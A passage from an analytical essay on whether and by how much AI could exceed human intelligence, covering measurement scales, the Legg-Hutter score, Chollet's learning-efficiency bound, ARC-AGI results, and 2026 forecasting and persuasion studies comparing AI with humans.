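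The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose the difference between the machine and the experts varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. The machine must then lead by an average of 2 points over 100 tasks, but only 0.2 points over 10,000. An evaluator could therefore turn a trivial lead into a "superhuman margin" by adding more tasks. Statistical significance shows that a lead probably exists, but not that it is large.

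### What AI researchers were asked

The best-known series of surveys of AI researchers, from AI Impacts, centres on a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition doesn't require any particular margin, though surveys of AI researchers are sometimes cited as evidence that machines will far surpass humans.

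In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 per cent chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase in that time, for example by a factor of ten. The survey included an example figure for the increase in progress, but no figure for how much better than humans the machines would be.

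The question doesn't define "vastly". One researcher may have imagined a machine that makes half as many mistakes as a good lawyer, and another may have imagined DeepMind's threshold or Tegmark's 8 billion. Both could answer 60 per cent with very different gaps in mind. The answers suggest that many researchers don't expect progress to stop at the human level, though they were told to assume that machines reach it.

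There is also good evidence that small changes in wording can greatly change the answers. AI Impacts collected responses for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the researchers surveyed gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2042. The corresponding date for machines being able to automate every occupation was 2098. The two questions sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference. In the previous survey, which had 2,778 respondents according to Korzekwa (2024), the difference was 69 years.

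The sample has weaknesses too. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses in the latest survey after emailing invitations to almost 20,000 addresses, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Even with a better sample, "vastly" would remain undefined. The survey could instead ask about a lead twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. That wording would be clumsier, but respondents would all be answering the same question.

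## How far humans are from the theoretical optimum

Tests that only go up to human-level performance can't measure how far a machine exceeds it. Another approach is to ask how far people fall below the best performance any mind could achieve. If the gap is small, no machine can be much more intelligent than a person.

Researchers who think intelligence has a theoretical optimum disagree about how far humans are from it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, and they place even superintelligence below the theoretical maximum. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which can't go on forever. He reportedly thinks people are already close to the limit.

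### A score over every computable task

The maximum in the DeepMind paper comes from a formula that two of its authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π (anything that observes and acts) is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is a situation together with its rewards, such as a chess opponent and a rule that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple tasks count for much more than complicated ones.

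Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that gets the full reward in the simplest environment, 0.4 in the next and nothing in the last scores 0.6. An agent that gets 0.8 in all three scores 0.7. The highest possible score is 0.875. The real sum has infinitely many terms, but the weights never add up to more than 1.

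AIXI, an agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possibly the one it is in, and gives simpler environments a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the others. This way of making predictions is called Solomonoff induction. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward, and it explores only as long as it expects to learn something useful. On average over all computable environments, no other method makes fewer mistakes than Solomonoff induction, so AIXI also sets a limit on how much any learner can get out of a given amount of experience.

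No agent can have a higher weighted average across environments than AIXI, though another agent can beat it in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it and improve as they get more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing resources to improve linearly. This somewhat supports Chollet, because it suggests that the last part of the way to the optimum requires extremely large resources.

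### What a ceiling does to the multiples

No agent can score more than 1, so the human score limits how many times higher a machine's score can be. If humans scored 0.2, no machine could score more than five times as much.

| Human score | Highest possible multiple | Who has stated this multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | |
| 0.2 | 5 | |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | Wang |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | Son |
| 0.000000001 (10⁻⁹) | 1 billion | Gawdat |

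None of these men was talking about the Legg-Hutter score, but the table shows how low humans would have to score for their multiples to be possible on it.

Nobody knows the human score, because there are infinitely many environments to test people in and no program can calculate K for all of them. Genewein and colleagues use the score only to give their informal definitions some formal grounding. They assume a significant difference between human-level AI and superintelligence, but don't give a number for either.

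A score as low as 10⁻⁹ seems unlikely at first. Getting the full reward in just one environment with a 29-bit program would raise people's score by 2⁻²⁹, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, which is already above 10⁻⁹. Programs this short can describe only very simple environments, such as one that gives a reward whenever the agent repeats the same action, and people would surely get the full reward in that one.

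But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. The choice of language matters a great deal here, although theorists often consider it irrelevant because an interpreter of fixed length can translate any such language into any other. An interpreter of only 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. People might score close to the maximum in a language with short commands for conversation, cooking and recognising faces, but close to zero in one where these need long programs and the short programs describe arithmetic with enormous numbers. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may have practical consequences, and mention it as a way to adapt the measure to the world we live in.

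The zero of the scale is also partly a convention. Suppose the weights add up to 1, a person scores 0.6, and a machine scores 0.9, or 1.5 times the human score. If Legg and Hutter had let rewards run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the same performances would score 0.2 and 0.8, and the machine would have four times the human score. By Stevens's test, even this formal measure doesn't fully settle what "twice as intelligent" means.

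A low ceiling on the score also wouldn't mean a low ceiling on what machines can do, because the formula gives very little weight to the complicated tasks people usually have in mind when they worry or dream about superintelligence. If there were one environment for each program length, all the environments that need programs longer than 20 bits would together weigh about a millionth. A machine that could design a spacecraft might then score only a millionth more than one that was hopeless at everything complicated.

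### Chollet's rounder ball

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the programmer Alex Towell quotes Chollet's response to people who imagine intelligence as something like height and expect future AI to have an IQ of 10,000. Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", so that increasing it is less like "making the tower taller" than "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is round enough, any further improvement is marginal. According to Towell, Chollet claims that human intelligence is already close to the bound, though the lines Towell quotes don't mention humans.

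The idea of a conversion ratio comes from Chollet's earlier work. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game and could probably learn many other things, whereas a chess program may be able to do nothing else. The program's skill is evidence of its programmers' intelligence, which Chollet thinks people confuse with the program's own.

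He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, his formula is the average over many tasks of

skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalising is hard when a task differs a lot from what the system has practised. The blog post *Chollet general intelligence test* explains that if two systems do equally well at a task, the one that started with less knowledge counts as more intelligent. Similarly, if two beginners with the same prior knowledge reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more efficient. It is close to 100 times as efficient if their prior knowledge counts for very little, and less than that if it counts for more.

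This ratio has an upper bound because no learner can get more information out of its experience than the experience contains. For example, finding a number between one and a million by asking yes-or-no questions takes 20 questions if each one halves the range. No superintelligence could guarantee success with 19, because 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities. A person who needs 25 questions could improve by a factor of 1.25 at most, and a person who already halves the range each time can't improve.

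Chollet is right about tasks like this one, but in other tasks people may use only a small part of the information in front of them. A doctor looking at a large table of test results, for example, can easily miss a pattern that a statistics program finds at once. Measuring how close humans are to the optimum would require comparing them with an ideal learner on a wide range of tasks, and neither the 2019 definition nor the comparison with a ball provides that result.

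Improvements near the bound can also be important. One can measure roundness by dividing the surface area of a sphere by that of another shape with the same volume. A sphere scores 1 and a cube scores 0.81, so a ball is only 1.24 times as round as a cube, but only the ball rolls. Chess engines' results against people also have hardly any room left to improve, and the engines beat the best players almost every time.

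Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, contrasts bounded superintelligence with an unbounded kind that could reach levels impossible for us to understand. Chess shows one form the bounded kind could take, since people can still follow how the program AlphaZero plays, even if its style seems alien. That is reassuring, but following a good move afterwards is much easier than finding it or stopping it.

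### Where the two claims conflict

According to Towell, the theoretical optimum for Chollet's kind of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, the same prediction method that AIXI uses. Both sides can therefore agree that there is an upper limit, and on roughly what it is.

The DeepMind paper and Chollet differ on what should count. The DeepMind paper says AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". Chollet's ratio leaves out the number of machines and their speed. A million fast machines that each learn only as efficiently as a person would be no improvement by his definition, but they could pass DeepMind's practical test of outperforming a large group of experts.

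Chollet's better-known critics responded to an earlier essay of his, which argued against an intelligence explosion. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky examined whether the essay's arguments were valid, without trying to make the whole case for an explosion. Windows on Theory's *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) is more relevant to Chollet's comparison of intelligence to the roundness of a ball. It agrees with him on some points, but argues that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and ran faster than the real one. If so, how close each mind is to optimal matters less than Chollet suggests.

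Others, including the computer scientist Gurevich (2024) in *On a measure of intelligence*, doubt that efficiency at acquiring skills is the right definition of intelligence. One reason is that people also admire what a mind can do once it has finished learning. A mathematician who learned slowly and then proved a great theorem might have a lower ratio than a quick student who stopped at algebra.

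### Notebooks and working memory

Chollet argues in response that the advantages machines will have in speed and memory are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools", as quoted by Towell. A person with a calculator multiplies as fast as a computer, and one with a database has perfect recall.

Towell considers this the weakest part of the argument. Notes add storage but don't expand working memory, so a reader with 500 variables in a notebook can still think about only around seven of them at once (Bostrom put the number at four or five). A pattern that involves all 500 may not show up in any group of seven. Checking every group of seven, of which there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵, would take 47 million years at one per second.

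Chollet could reply that the person should use a computer program to look for the pattern. This would often work, but the program would then do the part of the thinking that the person can't. Counting such tools as human intelligence also raises the problem that led Genewein and colleagues to hold technology fixed at its 2010 level.

Towell's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how all of its parts, often thousands of them, affect one another, and people had tried for decades to predict it, even with supercomputers. AlphaFold is good evidence that there are useful patterns no human can hold in mind. However, it is weak evidence against Chollet's claim, because the program learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had already worked out, and Chollet would attribute its skill to that data.

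A wider working memory might even have a drawback. Towell thinks that the limit on human working memory forces us to compress what we know into simple models, which give us our ability to generalise. Genewein and colleagues report a similar argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who holds that people take in and pass on information so slowly that they have to form deep internal models of the world and of one another. A machine with far more bandwidth may not need such models and so may never develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human text seems to give AI models at least some of our abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

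A notebook can't provide some of the advantages they list. An AI can copy its memories exactly, and identical copies can share what they learn almost directly. If 1,000 copies each practise a job for an hour, every copy can then have the benefit of 1,000 hours of practice. Chollet's ratio wouldn't rise, because all 1,000 hours count as experience, but a human apprentice would need about six months of full-time work to get as much practice.

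Towell also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no method is best for every possible problem. He concludes that human intelligence is near-optimal only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a small social group. His conclusion is plausible, but the theorem supports it less than he thinks, because it treats all problems as equally likely. When some problems count for more than others, as simple ones do in the Legg-Hutter score, there can be a best method, and AIXI is one. His objection still holds in one respect, which is that the best method depends on the weights. Thexchoice of reference machine raises the same difficulty.

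### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new, so they ought to be the best evidence about his claim. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* frames this as a question of how quickly you can learn new skills. The original 2019 test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few example grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver has to learn how an interactive environment works, and what the goal is, by acting in it.

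| Test | Human result | AI system and date | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 85% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Claude Opus 4.6, at the test's release | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, standard software | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, with features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

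The figures for ARC-AGI-3 and the AI result on ARC-AGI-1 come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* reports that Chollet said average people got 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, but these people were workers from the online marketplace MTurk, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel doubted that they represented the average human. The human score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 means that people can solve every environment, though not necessarily that each person solves them all.

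For years these tests seemed to favour people. OpenAI's o3 model scored only 3 per cent on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The *Future of AI* chapter of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, offers an explanation: a model's parameters no longer change once training ends, so the model resembles a static database and struggles with anything new. Towell still accepted the human lead on the grid puzzles as real support for the claim that people are near the optimum.

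That inference was doubtful even before the models caught up, because people's lead over the AI of the time couldn't show how far they were from the best possible learner. People no longer lead on the original puzzles. If they solve 85 per cent of them, a machine can solve at most 1.18 times as many, and Claude Opus 5 has already made most of that gain. On ARC-AGI-3, AI models went from solving almost nothing to solving more than half in under six months.

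The two results for GPT-6 Astra also complicate Chollet's separation of intelligence from memory. The model scored 62.7 per cent, which ARC Prize treats as the figure to compare with other models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent inside software that better managed what the model kept in its context. Better memory handling thus closed nearly all of the gap with the human result, on a test meant to measure learning.

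High scores don't prove that models learn as efficiently as people, because Chollet's formula also counts everything a system learned before the test. Collections of training text have reached three trillion tokens, according to Genewein and colleagues. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words in 20 years. Three trillion tokens is about 15,000 times as much language, since tokens are a little shorter than words. By this measure, humans' lead in learning efficiency is a larger multiple than the lead Son predicts for machines.

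People learn from more than words. Each eye sends the brain roughly a megabyte of data a second, so by the age of four a child has received more than 100 terabytes through the eyes. A language model trained on three trillion tokens of text has received about 12 terabytes. If every byte counts equally as experience, the child has had about ten times as much as the model. Prior knowledge is just as hard to count. The human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, but it took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Depending on how experience and prior knowledge are counted, people could be thousands of times more efficient at learning than today's models or no more efficient at all, and neither result would show how efficient learning could be in theory.

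In remarks collected by Willison, Chollet describes ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic test he could make of adapting to new situations. He considers failing it a very bad sign, but thinks passing shows only that a system has some of this ability, not how close it is to human intelligence.

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues devised a test with the theoretical optimum at the top of its scale. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil describes superintelligence as a system that finds the key features of data flawlessly and predicts everything that isn't random, a definition no human can meet. The team gave language models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek problems that included predicting and generating short sequences, and some newer models did worse than older ones. Researchers could directly estimate people's distance from the optimum by giving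 them the same problems, at least for short sequences. Extending that estimate to science or politics would take further argument.

### Limits of physics and logic

The best possible learner would still face other limits. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limits to explain why a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy |
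| Real time | An experiment on an organism or an economy can't be rushed if nobody can simulate it accurately |
| Handling matter | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and making the others takes time and energy |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision, which limits prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems may take impractically long to solve exactly in the worst cases |
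| Logic | No program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop |

These limits also apply to people, so they restrict the gap only if people are already near them, and in some respects we clearly aren't. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Erdil estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even if each operation had to erase 1,000 bits, the physical limit at the same power would be about 7,000 times higher. A brain made of neurons may have little room for improvement, according to the essay on brain efficiency, but a computer doesn't have to be made of neurons. More operations wouldn't guarantee better thinking, however.

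Many limits from complexity theory concern only the worst cases, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often work well with much less computing power. For example, a delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route if it can quickly find one that is 1 per cent longer.

The DeepMind paper warns that its list doesn't easily show whether a superintelligence could achieve specific things, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. No known law of physics or logic forbids a cure for ageing, but it might require changes to cells in a living body that nobody can make, or trials that last for decades. Only biological research can show whether it does.

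## Sceptics who expect modest margins or reject the comparison

Chollet's claim that people are already near the optimum is about learning in general. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a claim that is easier to test. They expect machines to do little better than trained humans at some of the tasks people worry about most. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the comparison because he thinks "smarter than humans" has no meaning. The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could be faster than people and remember more, but denies that they could understand anything people can't.

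### Tools and irreducible error

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they don't expect machines to far surpass people, partly because people use tools. They argue that modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, and in that sense are "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They therefore see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

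That statement is hard to refute, because a person with a chess engine can simply copy its moves and play exactly as well as the engine does. Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves that in chess the human can hardly do better than defer to the machine. People with AI would match AI even if they contributed nothing. (The "human obsolescence" standard that the DeepMind researchers considered covers this case, since it asks whether the people add anything.)

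"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction is strongest for teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The paper makes the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

They chose these two tasks because they think that chance sets a limit on performance and that people are already close to it. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, shows what such a limit looks like. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and someone forecasts f, the expected score is

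(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and a good human forecaster says 60 per cent. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. The second term is the irreducible error, so a perfect machine that said 70 per cent would still score 0.21, which is only about 5 per cent better.

But p depends on what the forecaster can find out. An election may look like a coin toss to someone who reads only English newspapers and nearly certain to someone who has seen the local returns. A machine that reads more can therefore get below the limit that applies to a person. According to a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the best forecasters, or superforecasters, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters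 were therefore well short of the limit, but the study doesn't show how close the superforecasters were.

### Forecasting in 2026

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of people and programs had entered the summer tournament, which is run by the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether at least five people who hadn't been on a particular ship would catch hantavirus. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program by himself in Texas, and he estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

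The result surprised forecasters. In July, Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning. But finishing places don't show how far apart the entrants were, and Alexander estimated that each Cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck. The entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

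Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. This is close to the test Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because it uses a team of trained people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score in each round, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
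|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last round was tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots didn't help.

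The evidence on the human crowd is weaker. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction", and Alexander judged that ordinary AI models were approaching its accuracy in May 2026. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier test on 177 past questions, in which a model had a Brier score of 0.0934, 2 per cent better than the crowd's 0.0952. However, the researchers had statistically adjusted the model's probabilities but not the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, 5 per cent worse than the crowd. Tests on past questions can also leak the answers to the model.

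The Forecasting Research Institute suggested in July that AI had matched superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by the forecasting company Lightning Rod, reports that the superforecasters' median still ranked first, but that its lead over the best few systems was no longer statistically significant. The post also notes that the institute last surveyed the superforecasters in 2024, on different questions.

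The best machines have caught up with the best human forecasters but have not clearly passed them, so the essay's prediction about forecasting has held up so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but "now-falsified" is premature for forecasting.

But parity doesn't show that people are near the limit. Any machine that improves steadily will at some point be about as good as the best human. The chess program Rybka was in 2006, and chess engines kept improving after that. Alexander, who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote that he had never found a decisive refutation of this prediction, and proposed watching what happens next. If the bots level off at the best human level, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. Alexander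 expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

There are already hints both that AI forecasters can improve and that their room for improvement is limited. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that they can't read some web pages that people can, and that they are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability. Fixing these faults should make them more accurate, so they are probably not at their limit. But it also says that an AI does in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. If that week has 40 working hours, the AI is 80 times as fast, yet the extra research it can do has so far brought it only level with the best people. We would expect this if much of the remaining error were irreducible.

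Even when AI forecasts are only as accurate as human ones, they cost far less. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times. Alexander got one from an AI in five minutes for $8. That makes the AI at least 1,250 times cheaper and about 2,000 times faster, so a multiple like Wang's could come from price or speed without any difference in forecast quality.

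People may also keep a lead on harder forecasting questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, but that experts still thought it worse than top superforecasters at conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions matter more for choosing a policy.

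### Persuasion in 2026

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

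The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

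| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead | AI's shift as a multiple of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

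The last column follows from the two before it. It makes sense here because the measure has a true zero, since a shift of zero means the conversation changed nobody's mind.

AI was more persuasive than every human group, and no individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. The 48 per cent rate also limits any future lead on this measure, since a perfect persuader could convert only about twice as many people as these models did.

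The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of checkable claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

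This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the best humans matched the AI when speed and length were equalised. But the pair had also argued that the limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas. Speed apparently made the difference in a text conversation, and a real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down.

The experiment also differed slightly from the one their prediction describes. Each human worked alone and couldn't copy and paste, so even the debaters had to type every message from scratch. A team with a library of prepared paragraphs, which surely counts as a simple tool, might close much of the gap.

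The bigger difference is that people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy proposal in a survey. The fourth experiment came closer to testing self-interest. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, 3.2 times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

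Narayanan and Kapoor's essay already objects to evidence of this kind. When an earlier study tested whether AI could persuade people to give up a £20 bonus, they replied that people often give to charity of their own accord. A test with £1 at stake is weaker still, so it leaves open whether AI is much better than a skilled fraudster at getting people to harm themselves. No ethics committee would approve the experiment that could settle this directly.

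The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by only 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

### Is a lead of four or five points modest?

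The AI's lead over elite debaters can seem modest or extreme depending on the unit. It was 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which looks small. But after allowing for chance, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders in the same group typically differed by only about 0.7 points (one standard deviation). The AI's lead is 6.6 times that, which on an IQ test would be a score of about 199. The 0.7 is a rough estimate because the debaters averaged only 18 conversations each in the first experiment.

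The AI Futures Project's definition is a compromise. It requires a superintelligence to lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. If the canvassers' average of 6.9 stands in for the median professional, the best human leads by 3 points, so a superintelligent persuader needs a lead of 6. The AI averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments, which puts it well above the best human, and its lead of 4 points is two-thirds of what the definition requires.

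AI has beaten trained people at changing attitudes by a margin that is reliable and large enough to matter in a close election. That margin is far smaller than the lead of a chess engine, which takes about 98 per cent of the points against a world champion. The multiples over experts, from 1.4 to 3.2, are also far below any that Son or Wang has talked about.

### Kelly's many dimensions

Some sceptics reject such figures because they think the comparison makes no sense. Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. He asks readers to rank eight animals, including a squirrel and a blue whale, by intelligence. Nobody has a measure that would produce such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent than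 people in other ways. Kelly thinks AI will also be better than people at some things and worse at others, and he prefers to call it alien rather than superhuman.

A more recent article in the online magazine Persuasion goes further. It calls intelligence a subjective judgment, like "beauty" or "virtue", and any comparison of machines with human performance "a fool's errand". Yet it accepts that machines are proficient at specific tasks, and comparing performance on those tasks is enough to show that one mind is ahead of another.

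Suppose only three abilities matter. A person scores 6, 5 and 4 on them, and a machine scores 9, 7 and 8. The machine comes out ahead however people weight the abilities, so the comparison doesn't require a single measure of intelligence. If the machine scored 2 on the third ability instead of 8, the result would depend on the weights. The machine would win by 18 to 15 with equal weights, but lose by 36 to 51 if the third ability counted ten times as much as each of the others.

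This reply justifies calling a machine "smarter" but not "a thousand times smarter", because a lead on every dimension shows only that the machine ranks higher, not by how much. Scores can be compared as multiples only if each dimension has a true zero. If the scores in the example had one, the machine would be 1.5, 1.4 and 2 times as good as the person, and any weighted total would make it between 1.4 and 2 times as good overall. A thousandfold lead overall would therefore require at least a thousandfold lead in some ability.

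Kelly expects AIs to exceed us in many dimensions, but writes that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can beat people at every physical feat, while no single machine can beat an average person at all of them. He argues that engineering involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.

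This is a prediction about what people will build, and it could be right. But it implies that a machine better at everything would deserve to be called smarter, so the concept isn't meaningless. The analogy with physical machines is also doubtful, because one program can easily call on a thousand specialised programs, while nobody can combine a crane, a racing car and a sewing machine into one useful device.

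The evidence on trade-offs is mixed. The AIs that beat the debaters were general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, and the leading forecasting bots use the same kind of model. But specialisation still helps. Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that adapting a model for forecasting is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

Requiring a lead on every dimension is also too strict. By that test, humans aren't smarter than squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their acorns. Most people would say that this ability matters very little compared with language and science, and would give a machine's few weaknesses as little weight if they were equally unimportant. Whether they are is a matter of judgment, so people can still disagree about whether a machine with uneven abilities is ahead of humans.

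Kelly also objects that there is no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit. He argues that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence probably is too, and he asks why the maximum couldn't be us. Physicists would dispute some of his examples, but even if everything is finite, the limit on intelligence may be far above human level, just as the speed of light is more than 20 million times that of the fastest sprinter.

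He also sees no sign that AI is getting smarter exponentially, "no matter how you measure it", and says it doesn't get twice as smart even every three years. Chess is a counterexample to the first claim, since engines' odds of beating a fixed opponent have doubled roughly every two and a half years. But those odds are a poor measure of intelligence, so his second claim may still be true.

Kelly put the question to Kurzweil, who answered that AI improves by levels. Each new level requires an exponential increase in computing power and in the complexity of algorithms, so exponential progress in both adds levels at a steady pace. If so, a billion times the computing power would add only a certain number of levels, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that intelligence will expand a billionfold.

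### Deutsch on what people can understand

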